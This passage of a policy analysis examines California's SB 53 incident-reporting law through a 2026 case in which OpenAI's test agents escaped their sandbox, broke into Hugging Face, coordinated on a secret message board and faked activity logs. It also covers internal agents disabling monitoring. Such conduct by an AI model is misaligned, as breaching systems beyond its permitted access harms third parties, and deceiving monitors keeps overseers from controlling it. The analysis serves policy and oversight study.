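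The maximum penalty for one violation is small for a large developer, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue given the $500 million revenue threshold. The Act does not specify whether a late report is one violation or a new one each day. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent, but only if the violation becomes known.

Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them. Suppose a start-up with revenue of $100 million trains a frontier model, and the model causes a reportable injury. The start-up must tell Cal OES within 15 days, but if it fails to, the Attorney General cannot seek the Act's penalty. Because SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, the Attorney General might instead try California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

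Whatever a company's size, Cal OES cannot search its records for unreported incidents, so the Attorney General will often depend on journalists, victims or employees to learn of them. The Act protects safety staff who go to the Attorney General, including those at the smaller frontier developers that the penalty clause leaves out.

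## The first year: AI break-ins that did not have to be reported

In July 2026, just over six months after SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the agents in an environment that should have had no internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents got out, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

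Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own. In their background paper for the August hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The known damage was fairly small, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer data sets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

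In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation. Brandon Pho of Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported its main findings: about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents were communicating in secret, about 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

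OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 logs of its own tests, and it found three cases in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. Claude had used an internet connection that an outside contractor had left open, and had not escaped from any containment. Anthropic's instructions had told the model that it had no internet connection. Meta disclosed unauthorised access by its AI systems too. Pho also mentioned a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed.

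### The August hearing

Two Assembly committees had already scheduled a hearing on AI and cybersecurity for 10 August, and the break-ins took up much of it. Jonathan Snow testified for Cal OES as the deputy director in charge of its Homeland Security Division, which includes Cal-CSIC. He said these cases differed from the threats Cal-CSIC usually briefs members on, because no human attacker had directed the intrusions. According to the CalMatters transcript, he also acknowledged that the state's information came from "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation".

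Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the portal had received any reports. Snow did not say whether it had. He said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, and that the OpenAI case "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53. The portal may therefore have been empty, or it may have received reports about something else. Snow also mentioned that large developers can send Cal OES their quarterly summaries of internal-use risks, but he did not say whether any had done so.

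Snow also did not explain which threshold he meant. He referred back to Bauer-Kahan's earlier description of the law, which was wrong. A loss of control is reportable if it injures one person, and deception of the developer is reportable even if it injures nobody. She had said that a loss of control counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. Neither of them brought up the deception clause, the only part of the definition that the break-in had a realistic chance of meeting. Cal OES may have considered the clause privately, but nothing said at the hearing shows that it did.

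OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, was more cautious than Snow. When Bauer-Kahan raised the law's limits, Lindsay said that the company was still finishing its investigation and that he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification today". He offered to return to the question afterwards.

Bauer-Kahan then asked whether Cal OES thought the law gave the state enough information. Snow said the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators to change them if needed. Bauer-Kahan replied that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything SB 53 would produce.

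After the incidents, Snow said, Cal-CSIC had briefed frontier developers on their reporting duties and scheduled more meetings. It was also writing standard operating procedures to give the state clear options for responding to a serious report and to involve the right agencies. By then, SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months. The late start on procedures is understandable if few or no reports had come in, but it would have been a problem if an emergency had occurred in the spring.

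Snow did not tell the committees how many people handle SB 53 reports or what the work costs, and no member asked. On the day of the hearing, the Governor of California (2026) announced an AI cyber defence programme to help state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic's witness said the programme was within Cal-CSIC. It may bring in useful expertise, but defending a water system is different work from judging a developer's account of what its model did.

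### Whether OpenAI had to report

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out, because each requires a harm that did not occur. OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense of the words, but the agents injured no one. The cost to Hugging Face was nowhere near a billion dollars. Even on the looser reading of the catastrophic-risk clause, under which smaller harms can count, somebody would have to show that a raid on test answers had put dozens of lives or a billion dollars at risk. (Under the July 2025 draft, Hugging Face's losses might have been enough.)

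That leaves the clause on deception, with its exception for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" and its condition of materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI but could not tell. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but a model can do that openly, and nothing published by then showed whether they had tried to hide it. METR's findings a month later filled much of this gap. An agent that fakes its activity log gives false information to the people who use the log to supervise it. The agents were also communicating in secret, so it seems weak to argue that they faked the logs for some other reason, such as getting a better score, and misled the monitors only as a side effect.

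The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. It covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. KQED read the exception more broadly, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation the company was running. Arnold and Llerena similarly doubt that the exception applies, because the test aimed at a specific hacking task in a controlled environment and, as far as they know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that covering one's tracks is a normal part of hacking, so a hacking test with the safeguards off invites it. This would be more persuasive if the agents had hidden their tracks only from the test's intended targets. Falsifying records that OpenAI itself used does not appear to have been part of the exercise.

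The risk condition is much harder to settle, and Arnold and Llerena consider it the most difficult to meet. They write that autonomous hacking ability makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and that a break-in with limited financial loss and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. However, the clause concerns risk rather than harm already done.

 

The definition of catastrophic risk includes two kinds of model behaviour that occurred in July: carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. Hundreds of agents acted together in these ways for days, and OpenAI did not stop them. The result could have been far worse if they had attacked a hospital network or a power company. However, the clause requires a material increase in risk, and OpenAI could say that it was testing its models because it already knew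 they were capable hackers.

The case for a duty to report is therefore stronger than Snow suggested in that brief answer, though a court could reasonably decide either way. Snow also gave the answer roughly two weeks before the findings on the faked logs came out. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident by 21 July, its report was due by 5 August, before the hearing. If it recognised the deception as late as 26 August, when it published its own report on the incident, the deadline was 10 September.

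Anthropic's cases are simpler because Claude used a connection that someone had left open, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude deceived the company. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's witness at the hearing, added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the mandatory reporting rules would not have applied to it, whatever it did.

### The argument over the law

Cal OES defended the threshold in a statement to Mission Local, saying that legislators had not meant AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident they were involved in. This is a fair point about ordinary incidents such as a payroll hack, which an AI company has no special reason to report to an office concerned with catastrophic AI risk. It is less convincing about the Hugging Face incident, in which AI models were the attackers.

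Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom, gave a different defence, telling Pho that his inquiry ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Snow had made a similar claim in August, but the law changes only when legislators amend it.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished. By September, when he was running for Congress with AI safety as one of his themes, he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the older bill would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and would have required companies to take more measures against loss of control. He also thought it unclear what OpenAI had known and when.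 An auditor with a legal mandate could have investigated that question, which METR had agreed not to pursue.

Bauer-Kahan went further, saying at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Pho took her to be talking about the thresholds for harm. But she had just said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, and she later listed computing power and money among them, so she may have meant that the law might not yet apply to anyone, not that companies were breaking it. That worry was probably out of date, because LawAI had identified two frontier developers by January, including OpenAI. Guru suggested considering a lower computing threshold, since less capable models were now also doing dangerous things.

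Arnold and Llerena object to both the scope and the design of the reporting rules. A developer may need to investigate to learn whether its model deceived anyone or raised catastrophic risk, but SB 53 doesn't require a report until the developer knows. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows, and would give agencies the power to make rules and investigate. They note that even a mandatory report on Hugging Face could have left out how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

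OpenAI asked for a stricter law on 21 August, having lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted developers to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements and to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that fails to monitor its agents may never have anything to report. Required monitoring would address this weakness, which a wider definition of an incident alone would not.

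Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI made much the same argument against state regulation in 2025. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary. The rules would hurt start-ups less if legislators applied them only to large frontier developers, because companies with revenue below $500 million would then be exempt.

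### The governor's order and the Attorney General's lawsuit

Governor Newsom responded on 18 September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). He told the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and national experts and to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. Its recommendations had to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that would take in "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover those that large developers had recently reported. The request implies that the governor, like Cal OES, thought the existing definition did not cover them, or at least not clearly.

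The order also asked for advice on a "kill switch" for frontier models and on placing independent inspectors inside the largest companies. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, noted that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, and that the recommendations could form the basis of a special legislative session. A governor cannot amend a statute by executive order, so developers' duties to Cal OES stayed the same. The order also set 2027 deadlines for carrying out two laws Newsom had signed that month, on independent verification organisations and AI auditors, but neither law widens incident reporting.

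On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the governor's working group in 2025. The paper focuses on how California should implement its existing law, which matters because even a much wider reporting duty would be of little use without people able to interpret the reports.

Six days later Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He had already subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cal OES has no subpoena power under SB 53. The investigation seems to have produced information that the reporting channel did not. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents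 in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can use a violation of another statute to prove one. But Cal OES had already told legislators that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, so a claim that OpenAI should have reported it would have been awkward to bring.

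Bonta mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The complaint also includes an allegation close to the wording of SB 53's deception clause. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta as writing that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also argued that the company's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure. If he can prove both points about the July agents, that would do much to show that the incident was reportable after all.

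OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled.

Boone also mentioned a later discovery that may fit SB 53 better than the Hugging Face case. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because the agents were deployed internally, the exception for evaluations would be less likely to apply. The agents would still have had to use deception and show a material increase in catastrophic risk for the incident to be reportable. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to Cal OES, because incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act.

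### The November proposals

The Government Operations Agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. The governor said the agency had consulted Cal OES and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. The agency proposed that California expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Under the proposal, companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

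For Cal OES, the reporting proposal may matter more than the shutdown power in the headline of CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An order to shut down a model is useful only if officials learn of the danger in time, and in July they learned of it from the companies' public statements. Both proposals still need legislation, and legislators would have to decide which incidents to add to the reporting requirement and whether Cal OES should be able to investigate them.
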